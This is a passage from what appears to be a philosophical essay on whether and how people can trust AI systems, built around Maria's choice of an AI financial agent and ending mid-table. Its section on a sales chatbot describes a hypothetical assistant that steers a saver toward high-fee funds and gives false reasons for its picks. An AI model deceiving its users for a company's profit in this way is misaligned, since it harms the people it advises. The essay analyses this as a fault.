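Viehoff's argument that feelings favor neither side is less convincing. Like Stout, he points out that minor lapses do not feel like betrayal, and he adds that a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels far more than disappointment. He concludes that failures of trust always involve an unexpected reversal. But a bookshelf's collapse and rain after a good forecast are unexpected too. Surprise is too common to distinguish failures of trust, and Nguyen's further requirement of integration excludes cases like the shelf.

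Agent-centred accounts also explain distrust better than Nguyen's account, which treats it as a habit of checking. An auditor questions the financial records of every company she examines, including those she believes to be honest, and it would be odd to say that she distrusts them all. Conversely, if Maria becomes certain that her agent favours an expensive fund, she has nothing left to question, but that is when she would want to say that she distrusts it. Viehoff himself argued that people need the word "distrust" to criticise technology, but on Nguyen's account the word carries no criticism.

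Viehoff sees some reason to favour a moderate account of trust, such as the philosopher Philip Nickel's. Nickel holds that people trust a system when they give it discretion over something they value and believe it ought to serve its purpose. If the system fails, he directs blame at its designers.

### Habit, confidence and a separate kind of trust

The obvious objection to Nguyen is that he describes habit or confidence and calls it trust. A man who has not thought about his smoke alarm for ten years has stopped questioning whether it works, but perhaps only because he is lazy. Motive-based theorists could say that Maria's dealings with her adviser have a moral side that her dealings with an alarm lack.

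Part of Nguyen's answer is that trust has some resistance to doubt. If the man would test the alarm at the slightest doubt, he neither trusts nor distrusts it. This does not completely separate trust from habit, since habits resist change too. A better reply is that two people with the same evidence can rely equally on the same thing and still differ in whether they keep questioning it. This difference affects how much attention they have for other things and how they experience a failure, and "reliance" does not describe it. Nguyen adds that even if trusting the ground is a metaphor, we still need to explain why people choose that metaphor after an earthquake.

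Nguyen uses one word for both forms of trust because both extend what a person can do. Maria can enlist an adviser who responds to her needs, or she can build a tool into her routine and stop thinking about it. The similarity is real, but the two relationships are still different. Nguyen does not claim that trusting an app is just like trusting an adviser, so the objection does not succeed.

Viehoff doubts that two forms of trust can coexist, because they lead to contradictory conclusions about cases like that of Kant's neighbours. The contradiction disappears if speakers make clear which form they mean. The neighbours may have trusted Kant as people trust a clock, without trusting him as people trust someone who has given his word. Viehoff grants that trust may take more than one form in this way but does not pursue the possibility.

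Zanotti and colleagues go further and argue for a separate notion of trust in AI. They think it shares three features with trust between people: the trusted party must be reliable, reliability is not enough, and the truster is vulnerable in an uncertain situation. Besides reliability, trust in people usually requires something like motives or moral obligations, while trust in AI requires ethical features of how people design and use the system, such as fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy. Their example is software that detects skin cancer from images. Such systems have matched or beaten human experts in tests, but some have performed much worse on dark skin.

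A critic could call that failure ordinary unreliability for some patients. The proposal is more useful when an agent carries out every trade correctly but conceals how it ranks the funds. Even so, Zanotti and colleagues mainly describe what a system must be like to deserve trust, and say less about the attitude of the person trusting it. Nguyen does the reverse, so the two accounts could complement each other, although Zanotti and colleagues group his view with those they think leave out ethics.

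Donati also wants a middle position. She rejects both the claim that trust in AI is simply misplaced and the attempt to stretch theories of "genuine" trust to cover it, because she thinks both leave out the moral side of people's relationships with AI. She compares a thermostat, whose failure leaves a room cold, with a self-driving car that takes someone's children to school and makes split-second decisions on the way.

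High stakes alone cannot distinguish the car from a ladder, since a badly made ladder can kill someone too. Donati argues more convincingly that the car evaluates situations and acts without supervision, so when something goes wrong there may be a decision to criticise as well as a broken part. She offers her alternative as a sketch, and it is not yet a definition that could compete with Nguyen's.

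### When Maria stops checking

Nguyen thinks people could not manage without unquestioning trust, because nobody has time to check everything. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list in an online document, and when he is at the shop he buys whatever is on it. His wife can therefore direct what he does without persuading him, and so could Google, by adding or deleting items. He compares this attitude to a country opening its borders with another, where removing the checks creates both efficiency and vulnerability.

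Suppose Maria chooses the AI agent. For three months she opens its app every morning and compares each transfer with her bank statement, and they all match. By autumn she looks only at the amount she can spend that month, and she spends it. When she sees a $40 charge she does not recognise, she assumes there is a reason for it. On Nguyen's account, she used to rely on the agent and now trusts it, although the agent has not changed. Whether three months of matching statements justified the change in her attitude is a separate question about evidence.

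With the chatbot, she might have placed each trade without thinking, but having to place it would have given her an occasion to ask whether it was wise. The agent places the trades itself, so once she stops opening the app, she may have no occasion to ask.

If the agent then sent her property tax payment to the wrong account, Nguyen would expect her to feel much as she would if she discovered she had forgotten an appointment she was sure she remembered. That is plausible, and she would not feel the same way about a broken toaster. But the feeling would not help her work out who owed her an explanation or a refund, which she would probably care about more.

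Nguyen's account better explains how Maria's position could get worse without her noticing. He points out that Google Search can change without its users knowing, which also changes the part of their thinking they have handed over to it. Maria tested her agent in the spring. If the provider replaces the underlying model in October, her tests no longer cover the model she is using, and her settled disposition not to check makes her less likely to find out.

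The app could also change Maria's goals. Nguyen's example is fitness trackers, whose daily scores can change people's reasons for exercising. Maria wanted a steady income from her $200,000. If the app shows her each week how her returns rank against other users', she may start to care about her rank and approve riskier investments to improve it. Nguyen would call her technologically gullible if she let an app into her life this readily, even if everything it told her was true. She was careful about the transfers, but checking them more often would not have led her to ask whether the ranking was worth caring about.

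## The view that a machine can have obligations to live up to

If Maria's agent sends her property tax payment to the wrong account, she will think it was supposed to send the money elsewhere. Some philosophers base trust on obligations like this one. They ask what the trusted party is obliged to do and whether it will do it, rather than whether it means well or whether the truster has stopped checking. On this view, a machine might deserve trust without feeling anything, as long as it has obligations.

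### Hawley's commitment account

Katherine Hawley developed the best-known theory of this kind in a 2014 paper and a 2019 book, *How to Be Trustworthy*. On her account, Maria trusts her adviser to review her funds if she believes he has a commitment to review them and relies on him to meet it. She distrusts him if she believes he has the commitment but does not rely on him to meet it. If she thinks he has no such commitment, she neither trusts nor distrusts him to review them.

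The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Hawley's case of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. His colleagues may come to rely on the leftovers, but he never committed to feeding them. If he eats everything himself one day, they can be disappointed but have no right to feel betrayed.

Hawley understood commitments very broadly. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Tallant quotes her as saying that they can be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, welcome or unwelcome, and that they can come with a role. Maria's adviser may therefore have commitments he never stated. But Hawley did not think that everyone has a commitment to do whatever morality requires. She imagined two armed strangers meeting in a Wild West desert where everyone knows that anything goes. If one shoots the other, he shows many vices, but he is not untrustworthy, because he had made no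 commitment to let the other man live.

Motive plays no part in Hawley's account, so the adviser who feared for his licence could pass her test. Her reasons come partly from thinking about distrust. *Trusting What Ought to Happen* reports her example of an honourable opponent, who may bear someone ill will without deserving distrust. The commitment need not be made to the truster. In another of her cases, a friend promises a girl a lift home from a party, and the girl's parent relies on that promise and drinks several glasses of wine. Hawley says the parent trusts the friend, although the friend promised the parent nothing.

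On this view, a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments by working diligently to meet the ones he has and being cautious about taking on new ones. An adviser who knows nothing about foreign pensions can stay trustworthy by declining to advise on them.

### Unused promises and lucky successes

Tallant argues that Hawley's definition of distrust covers too much. In his example, an online shop promises to deliver before Christmas, and Hilary knows from experience that it will. She buys the present from a local shop instead, because it is cheaper there and she likes to support local businesses. She believes the online shop has a commitment and she does not rely on it, so Hawley's definition implies that she distrusts it, but she plainly doesn't. Jason D'Cruz also argues that someone can decline to rely on a person without distrusting them.

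To address this, Tallant adds that a distrustful person holds back because she doubts whether she can rely on the other party. He also allows people to trust someone they are not relying on, if they believe they could rely on that person to meet the commitment. Kelsall drops the requirement of actual reliance and defines trust as the belief that the other person would keep the commitment if one did rely on them. Either change deals with Hilary's case without affecting the central idea.

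Matthew Bennett's objection in *Demoralising Trust* is more fundamental, because he thinks the commitment must also motivate the trusted party. In his example, Charlie agrees to have dinner with Bennett on Thursday, forgets, and accepts David's invitation for the same evening. Bennett knows that both invitations are to the same dinner, so he can be sure that Charlie will do what she committed to do, but he would not take this as evidence that she is trustworthy.

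Bennett distinguishes two kinds of commitment. A normative commitment binds someone because of what he has said or done, whether or not he cares about it or realises he has made it. A psychological commitment is an attachment to a person, project or value that gives someone reasons to act. Bennett thinks close relationships depend on the psychological kind. He leaves open whether relying on someone to keep a promise, which is a normative commitment, counts as trust. People often ask for promises because they do not trust each other.

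Bennett uses the distinction to answer Andrew Kirton's counterexample to Hawley. Someone may legitimately feel betrayed on learning that a sexual partner is also sleeping with other people, even if the partner never agreed to be exclusive. Bennett replies that the hurt person had assumed a psychological commitment. That assumption may have been wrong from the start, or the partner's feelings may have changed, so trust can fail painfully without anyone being at fault. For the same reason, a user's feeling that a chatbot has betrayed her would not show that it had broken a commitment.

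If Bennett is right, a machine needs something like values and an ability to act on the reasons they provide. But Charlie turns up to the dinner only by luck, and would have missed it if David had chosen another restaurant. Her case may therefore show only the need for a dependable tendency to keep commitments, which a machine could have.

### Obligations that come from functions

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition of this sort. They first consider whether Hawley's account could apply to AI directly. A program for detecting cancer makes no promises, but one might say that its design commits it to finding tumours. But designs can be bad. Suppose one program's design leaves it unable to recognise the most common tumours, and another is designed to crash whenever it encounters one. Both work as designed, so both meet their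 commitments, yet neither is as trustworthy as a program that finds the tumours.

Simion and Kelp also reject the idea that something can be trustworthy by committing to very little. A self-driving car that never committed to driving anyone to City Hall would break no commitments, but they think it would be less trustworthy than a car that accepted the trip and sometimes failed. This objection is weaker, because the first car seems useless rather than untrustworthy, like an adviser who takes no clients.

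Their own account first defines trustworthiness for a particular task. Something is maximally trustworthy to do a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to fulfil its obligations to do that task, and it is more trustworthy the closer it comes to this maximum. Calling something trustworthy without naming a task means that it comes close enough on all the tasks that matter in the conversation. The context determines which tasks matter and how close is close enough. For example, a patient and a hospital's owners may have different tasks in mind when they call the same doctor trustworthy.

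Simion and Kelp speak of obligations where Hawley speaks of commitments. This matters because the stranger in the desert has a moral obligation not to murder anyone, so on their account shooting would count against his trustworthiness.

A machine's obligations come from its functions, which are of two kinds. A design function is what the makers intended the thing to do. An etiological function is a benefit that earlier things of the same type provided and that helps explain why the type still exists. Pumping blood is the etiological function of hearts because it kept our ancestors alive, and so hearts continued to exist. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses, since its maker intended it to cut and people kept making knives because they cut. If the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological one takes priority. The program that cannot detect ordinary tumours therefore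 fails an obligation even though it follows its design, since programs of its type exist largely because they find tumours.

Kelp and Simion replied in *Trustworthy AI* (2024) to a symposium on their account in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*. Dong-yong Choi had objected that something can have a function without having any obligation to fulfil it. They reply that the obligation applies only when the thing is working normally in normal conditions, so a satellite navigation device that nobody installs in a car violates no obligation by failing to guide anyone.

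That reply explains when "should" applies to a device, but not why "should" amounts to an obligation. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks critics ought to grant the point, since it is hard to deny that machines have functions or that functions bring norms. It is safer to grant that machines are subject to norms without granting that these norms are obligations. A failing heart falls short of a standard, but it does not owe its owner anything. Functions likewise give Maria a standard for judging her agent, but they do not settle whether the agent owes her what the standard requires.

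Choi's other objection is that a person who does more than duty requires seems more trustworthy than one who does only their duty. Kelp and Simion reply by comparing two nurseries with the same record, except that one gives the children a sticker every week. Parents may prefer that nursery without finding it more trustworthy. They might well trust it more if it served healthier meals instead, but feeding children well is arguably something a nursery ought to do anyway.

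### Deriving safety, fairness and explainability

Lists of what makes AI trustworthy, such as the one in the EU guidelines, usually include safety, fairness and explainability. Simion and Kelp complain that the lists do not explain why these properties belong together or when one of them can be left out. Their account is meant to supply the explanation, in four steps:

1. An AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to fulfil its obligations.
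2. Its obligations come from its functions, and the etiological function has priority.
3. The etiological function is the benefit that explains why systems of that type continue to exist.
4. A property therefore makes a system more trustworthy if having it is part of working in the way that provides this benefit.

If people keep using self-driving cars because the cars get passengers to their destinations unharmed, then safety is part of the cars' function. A car that reaches City Hall but injures its passenger has not fulfilled that function.

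Fairness would follow in the same way if, say, a program that sorts job applications was kept in use because it picked out good candidates from every group. A program that overlooked good candidates from one group would then be failing at its task.

Simion and Kelp think that a program which scores people's creditworthiness plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why in order to improve their scores. They think a program that diagnoses a complicated illness may have no such obligation to patients, because explanations are meant to produce understanding, and no explanation would give most patients much understanding of how the program works.

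The derivation depends on why a program has been kept in use. A lender may keep a credit-scoring program because it reduces losses from bad loans, even if it is less accurate about a small group of applicants or gives rejected applicants no explanation. Fairness and explainability would then not be part of the benefit that keeps the program in use. Simion and Kelp do say that these properties matter only insofar as they are part of proper functioning. Their account therefore explains why fairness sometimes belongs on the lists, but the lists are meant to require fairness even when unfairness is profitable.

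### A chatbot that sells expensive funds

Suppose an investment company offers Maria a free chatbot designed to steer customers towards funds that charge 1.5% a year, when similar funds charge 0.1%. On $200,000, the first year's fee would be $3,000 instead of $200. The chatbot is polite, never breaks down and is very good at selling. The company keeps it, and other companies copy it, because it brings in fees. Selling the expensive funds is therefore its design function as well as its etiological function, and it fulfils both. By Simion and Kelp's definition, it seems to be highly trustworthy.

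Carter raises this problem with YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching and which has promoted conspiracy theories in the process. One solution would be to count only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as recognising tumours or faces. The sales chatbot would then no longer qualify as trustworthy, but neither would AlphaCode, whose function is to write useful code, and Carter sees no good reason to class AlphaCode with the recommender.

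Kelp and Simion keep the wider range of functions and accept part of the conclusion. They say that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not preventing conspiracy theories, because preventing them is not one of its functions. Similarly, the chatbot would be trustworthy when it comes to selling expensive funds but not finding Maria a suitable one. They add that someone can be a trustworthy gang member, who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders, without being a good person. The chatbot could be a trustworthy salesman in the same sense. Moral norms still apply to the people who use such a system and may give them reason to change it or stop using it, but Kelp and Simion hold that these norms do not affect how trustworthy the system is.

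Kelp and Simion's reply correctly implies that Maria should not trust the chatbot to find her a suitable fund. But it implies the same about her kettle, since finding funds is not the kettle's function either. The chatbot, unlike the kettle, has a fault as an adviser, because it talks to her as an adviser would and uses her answers against her. The reply does not capture that difference.

They can also appeal to the priority of etiological functions. If the chatbot belongs to the type "financial advice chatbot", and chatbots of that type exist because they have helped savers, it is defective in the same way as the program designed to crash on tumours. If it belongs to the type "sales chatbot", it works perfectly. The account needs a way to decide which type matters, and that decision should not be left to the company that profits from the confusion.

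A rival proposal in the same journal, modest anthropocentrism, derives a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice, taking into account how the system changes that practice. AI systems take over work that people used to do, such as diagnosing patients or advising savers, and this work belongs to practices with rules about what participants may expect of each other. Under this proposal, a system does not have to be conscious or morally responsible to have obligations, and it does not inherit every duty of the person it replaces. For example, a diagnostic program need not explain its results if a doctor is available who can, but it acquires that obligation if doctors come to depend on it so much that they lose the ability.

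Maria tells a company's chatbot about her savings and asks what to do with them, and it recommends a fund. People who give such recommendations ought to consider the client's needs and say whether they gain from the sale. The chatbot fails to do either, however well it does what the company wants.

Kelp and Simion reply that a practice can have a bad purpose, and a system that served that purpose well would again count as trustworthy. A defender of the proposal could say that only patterns of behaviour which benefit everyone, or which let people hold each other properly accountable, are social practices at all. But then the recommender may not belong to a social practice, in which case it would have no obligations under the proposal. Kelp and Simion also warn against applying moral norms to every machine that takes over human work, since it is implausible that a factory robot acquires moral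 duties by replacing a worker.

The factory robot is a less serious problem than they suggest, because it does not tell people anything or invite them to follow its advice. The worry about purposes is harder to answer, since a company could call its chatbot a "sales assistant" and say that the practice is selling. Even so, what the chatbot invites customers to think it is doing seems a better guide to its role than the company's name for it. Modest anthropocentrism handles this better than an account based only on functions.

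### Can a language model commit itself?

A machine's functions and roles give it obligations that it never agreed to. People also create obligations by making promises, and a chatbot produces sentences that look just like promises. For example, Maria's chatbot might write, "I'll check the fees on your funds every month and warn you if they rise."

The assurance theory of testimony, defended by the philosopher Richard Moran, explains what giving one's word adds to evidence. A thermometer provides evidence about the temperature. Someone who tells Maria that a fund has no exit fee gives her evidence too, but he also takes responsibility for the truth of what he says and invites her to take his word for it. If she believes him and he is wrong, she has grounds for complaint against him. A promise works similarly, except that the speaker takes responsibility for what he will do.

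Simion and Kelp argue that the practice of telling people things survives because it gives them knowledge, so a statement is defective if the speaker does not know it to be true. By this standard, a chatbot's false statement about an exit fee could be defective even if no one had offered Maria an assurance.

Researchers have recently disagreed about how close chatbots come to making assertions. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne find strong reasons both for and against saying that chatbots assert things. They conclude that chatbots make "proto-assertions", an intermediate category based on how children come to assert things. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think that training a language model for accuracy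 may give its outputs this function, but that people still cannot sanction it.

A promise about next month, unlike a statement about today's fees, requires something to keep track of it and act on it. A chatbot that loses the conversation when Maria closes the window cannot do this, even if it wrote that it would. One with a stored record and a scheduled task can, but this alone does not give it a commitment, since an alarm clock also does what someone has set it to do. On Bennett's distinction, the model would have a psychological commitment only if it valued something that gave it a reason to check. A normative commitment does not depend on caring, but it needs a party that the obligation can bind. If the provider replaces the model in October, it is unclear whether the new model would inherit the promise, or whether the promise ever belonged to a model at all.

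The sentence about fees could therefore belong to any of three situations.

- **The model commits itself.** It would have to remain in existence in some relevant sense, keep track of what it had undertaken and treat the undertaking as a reason to act, for example by doing the check even when a new instruction made it inconvenient. Hawley would not ask why it kept its word, but it would still need to be something that can give its word.
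- **The provider commits itself through the model.** If the company advertises monthly fee checks and has set up the chatbot to offer them, Maria has the company's word, much as she would if a clerk had read out the offer. The model does not need a mind for this. Whether the law would make the company pay for a missed check is a separate matter.
- **Nobody commits.** The model may have produced the sentence because helpful people often say such things, while the service has no way to run monthly checks and the company has never offered them.

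Maria can't tell these apart by reading the sentence. She could find out whether the service runs scheduled checks and whether the company describes them as part of what it offers. If both answers are no, she has good reason to think nobody has made a commitment. She might still trust the chatbot in Hawley's sense, which requires only that she believe there is a commitment and rely on it. Her trust would rest on a mistake, and her disappointment in March would not mean that someone had broken a promise to her.

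For current AI systems, the provider is usually the most plausible source of a real commitment. A model with a lasting memory and stable aims would be a harder case, since it could do much of what keeping a promise involves. Even then, it would be unclear whether the model had committed itself to anything or was only carrying out a task.

### Malle's moral attributes

*Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, by the psychologist Bertram Malle, describes trust as an expectation that the other party has the attributes that make it worthy of trust. In a study by Malle and Daniel Ullman, participants sorted 41 words and phrases related to trust into as many groups as they liked, and 74% made four or more. The words formed five clusters, of which two (competence and reliability) concern performance and three (being ethical, transparent and benevolent) are moral. Malle suggests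 that a morally trustworthy language model would need the three moral attributes.

Malle proposes that to be ethical, a system needs to represent the norms of a particular community and situation, including how strong each norm is, and update them when people correct it. To be transparent, it has to monitor itself, explain what it does and be truthful. Benevolence involves good manners, suitable goals, the ability to take another person's perspective, and empathy. Malle leaves open whether language models can have these attributes. For norms, he is working on behaviour trees, explicit structures that rank a system's possible actions by priority and that human teachers can revise.

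Malle and Ullman also have a questionnaire that measures how much of each attribute people see in a person or machine. Malle reports that trust in humans, robots and AI responds to evidence about these specific attributes. He also reports that about 20% of people decline to judge a robot's moral trustworthiness at all, and that they are more likely to decline when the robot is simple. The questionnaire is useful for finding out what people believe about a system, but they might rate a sales chatbot as benevolent just because it is charming.

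To test the attributes themselves, researchers would have to observe what the system does. For transparency, they could give two copies of a chatbot the same client and funds, but tell only one copy that a certain fund pays the company a commission. If that copy recommends the fund more often but attributes its choice to the fund's past returns, its explanation is false.

For the ethical attribute, the tester could have a client rule out tobacco companies, then check whether the chatbot follows her rule when a tobacco fund has the best returns, and whether it drops the rule when she changes her mind. For benevolence, the client could mention in passing that she will need $30,000 for a new roof next spring. A system that took her perspective would keep that money out of risky funds without being asked, even if the company lost a sale as a result.

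Maria's sales chatbot could do well on competence and reliability but fail on transparency and benevolence. With Malle's attributes, we can therefore describe its fault more specifically than by saying that giving suitable advice is not its function. The attributes do not settle Ryan's objection, because a system might protect Maria's roof money every time without caring about her.

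## The view that trust in a machine is trust in the people behind it

The people who built Maria's agent might care about her, or might at least owe her careful work, even if the agent itself cares nothing about her. Some philosophers therefore treat "I trust this app" as shorthand for trust in people. On this view, Maria relies on the app, and whatever trust adds to reliance concerns the people who design, run and regulate it. Durán and Pozzi call this the reductive account and credit it to Margit Sutrop. Joseph Pitt also argued that trusting technology means trusting people. Cook (2010), in *The technological trustworthy*, agreed with Pitt on this point but disagreed with him about what trust is.

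In 2010, Philip Nickel and two colleagues asked whether the notion of trustworthy technology makes sense. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, by Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, reports that Nickel found it unclear how a device could satisfy the accounts of trust that require a motive. On this view, the problem disappears because Maria trusts the people behind the device, who do have motives.

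### From engineers to companies

Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes trust in engineers as "linear but indirect", running from the user to the technology and then to the engineer. Patients usually meet their doctors, but drivers do not meet the engineers who designed a bridge. They presume that somebody designed it with suitable care. Nickel compares the engineers to the author and director of a play, who stay offstage but take most of the criticism for the performance.

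His main example is the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed dozens of workers. Most of the blame fell on Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer. He had extended a type of bridge design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing, and he was out of touch with the people on site, who could see the bridge straining. The collapse damaged public confidence in the whole profession. Many newly certified Canadian engineers still pledge to be aware of their responsibility to society and receive a ring to remind them of it.

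In this simple version, the public trusts engineers to apply current expertise with care. Cooper let people down by failing to do so. An engineer who hid a known weakness to keep a contract would have betrayed them.

After more recent failures, people have distrusted a wider range of organisations. When Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests and a motorway bridge collapsed in Genoa, people distrusted Volkswagen, the company that ran the bridge and the government bodies that oversaw such firms. Nickel explains the change by pointing out that governments took on more responsibility for technological risks during the twentieth century, and that large companies and their auditors later took over part of it. He suggests that people who find this arrangement too impersonal may look for a particular person to trust, such as Steve Jobs or Mark Zuckerberg. Maria might choose an app because she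 liked an interview with its founder, though she would learn little from it about how the company tests its software.

### Networks and diffuse trust

Caltagirone and colleagues start from the idea that trust is originally a relation between people and extends to machines only by analogy. Someone who trusts an artefact trusts its designers, who belong to a network of developers, producers and regulators. In trusting an output, she also trusts the process that led to it. She therefore trusts each member of the network to do their part of that process. The paper does not define betrayal, but a clear case would be a tester who signs off on tests that nobody ran.

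Caltagirone and colleagues, like Ryan, fear that talk of trustworthy machines shifts responsibility away from the companies that make and use them. They also admit that drawing attention to the network does not settle who is legally responsible for what an AI system does.

A large network makes it hard to say whom Maria trusts, because she could not name most of its members. Margaret Urban Walker uses the term default trust for the way people generally expect strangers to behave acceptably without thinking about it. This trust is diffuse when it has no particular person as its target. Someone who drinks tap water trusts whoever treats it to do so properly, even if she has no idea who they are. Maria can trust the people behind her agent in the same way. If one of them cut corners, that person would have let her down, even if she never learned who it was.

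Diffuse trust is harder to justify than trust in a known adviser. Maria could look up the adviser's record and talk to his clients, but she cannot do this for people she has never heard of. Her reasons for trusting them would have to concern the arrangements they work under, such as whether anyone checks their work and whether careless companies lose customers.

McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, include even more people in the network, arguing that public trust in generative AI also depends on politicians, media organisations, universities and government bodies, including those with no part in developing it. They conclude that policymakers who want people to trust AI must first restore trust in democratic institutions. This may explain well why people trust AI, but it is less useful for explaining whom they trust. If a newspaper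 review persuaded Maria that an agent was safe, she would be trusting the reviewer to have tried it out, but not to pay her property tax.

In *Trusting as a Moral Act*, a thesis from the University of Tübingen, Blanco (2025) thinks that people can trust an AI system itself, understood as a socio-technical tool, meaning the tool together with the people and practices around it. Its trustworthiness depends partly on what it can do and partly on how the people behind it represent its abilities. The user therefore trusts the system to perform as those people have led her to expect, and they would betray her if they knowingly misrepresented it.

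This account explains how the same program could be trustworthy when one company sells it but not when another does. Suppose a program pays household bills accurately but is poor at planning withdrawals from savings. A company that sells it to Maria as a bill payer describes it truthfully. If a second company sells her the same program as a retirement planner, she has reason not to trust what she is buying.

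### Can people trust a company?

Maria deals mostly with companies, not individual engineers. If nobody can trust a company, then "I trust this app" cannot be shorthand for trusting the company that makes it. Durán and Pozzi do not expect much difficulty in extending accounts of trust from individuals to institutions. For instance, they think it is appropriate to call the World Health Organization trustworthy because it put global public health first in its decisions about COVID-19.

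Katherine Hawley was more doubtful. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, she asked what we would lose if we described groups only as reliable or unreliable. With individuals, we would lose the difference between someone who breaks a commitment and someone who, like the colleague with the leftovers, merely stops doing something useful. Hawley thought we could manage without this distinction when dealing with groups.

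Suppose Maria's app company announces that its agent is safe. On Hawley's view, the spokesperson is responsible for doing her job properly, but she does not personally vouch for the statement's truth, and we need not suppose that the company does either. Hawley compared a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the designers, operators and maintainers responsible for making the reading accurate without thinking that any of them asserted it.

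Hawley recommended directing resentment at individuals too, even if we do not know who they are. Someone who finds graffiti on her front door can resent whoever wrote it, but she feels differently about the wind that blows litter into her garden. Where no individual is to blame, people can still be angry about living in a society with unreliable institutions.

This creates a problem for the derivative view, which explains trust in a machine as trust in the people or companies behind it. In Hawley's comparison, the company is another machine. If Hawley was right, Maria must trust the individuals who work at the company or oversee it, which again means trusting people she cannot identify.

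In *Trusting groups*, Matthew Bennett (2023) defends trust in organisations. He argues that a trustworthy organisation must be able to make commitments, act on them and respond to reasons other people give it. Companies make commitments when they sign contracts or choose to operate under regulations. He gives the example of a factory that may be polluting a town's water. A resident could test the waste water, read the evidence the company gave its regulator, or accept the company's public statement. She needs to trust the company only if she accepts its statement.

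Bennett also denies that trust in an organisation is just trust in its members. Someone can have confidence in an institution even if its staff have all changed or she knows nothing about them. She can also think well of everyone who works there but expect the bureaucracy to prevent them from succeeding.

Bennett concedes part of Hawley's point about resentment. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers, many people were angry with BP itself. Some philosophers say that to resent a wrongdoer is to demand that it feel the pain it has caused, which a company cannot do. Others reply that a company can have something that works like guilt. Bennett leaves this dispute open, because he thinks trust in a company depends on its ability to act on commitments, not on whether resentment towards it makes sense.

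Bennett's account fits Maria's case better than Hawley's. Hawley thought we can do without the idea of a trustworthy group, partly because we may require institutions to be reliable in whatever ways matter to us. She was sure we may require this only of public institutions, and she did not regard her arguments as conclusive. Maria cannot demand everything she would like from a private app company, so she needs to know what it has undertaken to do. Clark (2024) argues that businesses take on an obligation when they offer their reliability to others as a reason to act. A company makes this kind of offer when it advertises that Maria can stop worrying about her bills.

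However, if Maria can trust a company that has no feelings, why can't she trust an agent that has none? Someone who accepts Bennett's three requirements might think that a future agent could meet them. Caltagirone and colleagues answer that institutions consist of people, whereas machines have people behind them. A company understands a contract because some of its employees do. That difference is real, but it shows only how companies meet the requirements, not that nothing else could meet them.

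### When nobody chose the output

Nickel does not think the derivative view fully explains trust in automated systems. One of his objections is that we do not rely on engineers for the particular performance we need. If Maria's agent decides to sell some shares to cover her property tax, no engineer made that decision. If the agent learned its behaviour from data, perhaps no engineer could have predicted it either. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible for such an act. Even if somebody is, the difficulty for trust remains, because Maria needs the agent to choose the right shares, which the engineers did not undertake to do.

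The Quebec Bridge suggests a reply. People blamed Cooper for the collapse, though he did not choose it, because he should have tested the design and listened to those who saw the bridge failing. Developers can likewise test an agent on cases like Maria's, limit what it can do without her approval, watch for errors and correct them. Developers decide whether to take these precautions, so Maria can trust them to do so even if nobody can predict what the agent will do on Tuesday.

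The reply works, but it means that "I trust the agent to sell the right shares" combines two attitudes and is not simply shorthand for trust in people. Maria relies on the agent to make the sale, and she trusts the developers to have made that reasonable. The less the developers can predict how the agent will behave, the more careful they have to be. An engineer can calculate the load on a beam, but a developer who can't predict how a model will handle an unusual tax bill may need to have the agent stop and ask.

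Nickel also objects that the derivative view applies just as well to buses, bridges and banisters, so it does not explain what is special about trust in automation. Defenders of the view can accept this, since they need not think such trust is special. Nickel disagrees because we judge automated systems in ways we do not judge banisters. We ask whether an answer was relevant, whether the system interpreted a question correctly and whether it drew the right conclusion. He thinks that these judgments, the role of engineers and the human cues that designers build in together make it plausible to speak of trust in the system itself.

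His own conditions for warranted trust still give the designers a role. A user's trust in a system to do a task is warranted only if she would accept the reasons that influenced it after learning them and considering them rationally in light of her own interests. She also needs grounds for expecting the system to perform adequately, such as her own experience of it, her peers' judgement, or the designers' commitment to take her interests into account. Here the designers' commitment is evidence that Maria can trust the agent, whereas on the derivative view she trusts the designers themselves. The difference is easy to miss because the same facts about the company can support either kind of trust.

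### Trusting the company but not its model

Maria can trust a machine and the people behind it to different degrees, so trust in the machine is not just trust in those people. She may have trusted her bank for 30 years and still refuse to use its new chatbot, which once confused her two accounts. Or she may find an agent excellent while suspecting that the company behind it would sell her data if it could. The University of Cambridge page *What is trust in technology?* notes that people may reject a technology that works flawlessly because they do not trust it, while deeply flawed technologies can spread because people trust them.

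A defender can reply that people trust others to do particular things. Maria trusts the bank to keep her deposits safe but not to test chatbots. She trusts the engineers who built the agent to have made it accurate, but she doesn't trust the managers to respect her privacy. Her attitudes towards these people explain both cases, so we need not suppose that she has a separate attitude towards the software.

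This accounts for many of the examples, but not all of them. Suppose the developers are honest and careful, and they tell Maria that their model sometimes invents account numbers for reasons they have not discovered. She has no doubts about them, so she believes the warning and is wary of the model. Dividing the developers' work into smaller tasks will not turn this wariness into distrust of a person.

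The opposite case is also a problem for the reply. Bennett describes someone who disapproves of drug companies that care only about profit, but relies on them to develop a COVID-19 vaccine quickly because profit is a strong incentive. Maria could take the same attitude to an AI company. If the agent served her well for long enough, she might stop checking it and still think badly of the company.

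Defenders of the derivative view can say that in these cases Maria only relies on the software, or refuses to rely on it. This reply is consistent, and it is right if trust always involves thinking that someone owes the truster something. But it would not persuade Nguyen, who would say that Maria trusts the software once she stops questioning it. The derivative view accounts well for the moral side of people's dealings with machines, but it leaves out the attitude Nguyen describes.

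### The parties behind Maria's agent

If Maria gives an AI agent access to her $200,000, at least four companies may be involved. These are her bank, the company that develops the model, the company that builds the app around it, and a data connector, which links the app to the bank so that the agent can read her accounts and send instructions.

| Party | What Maria could trust it to do | How it could betray her |
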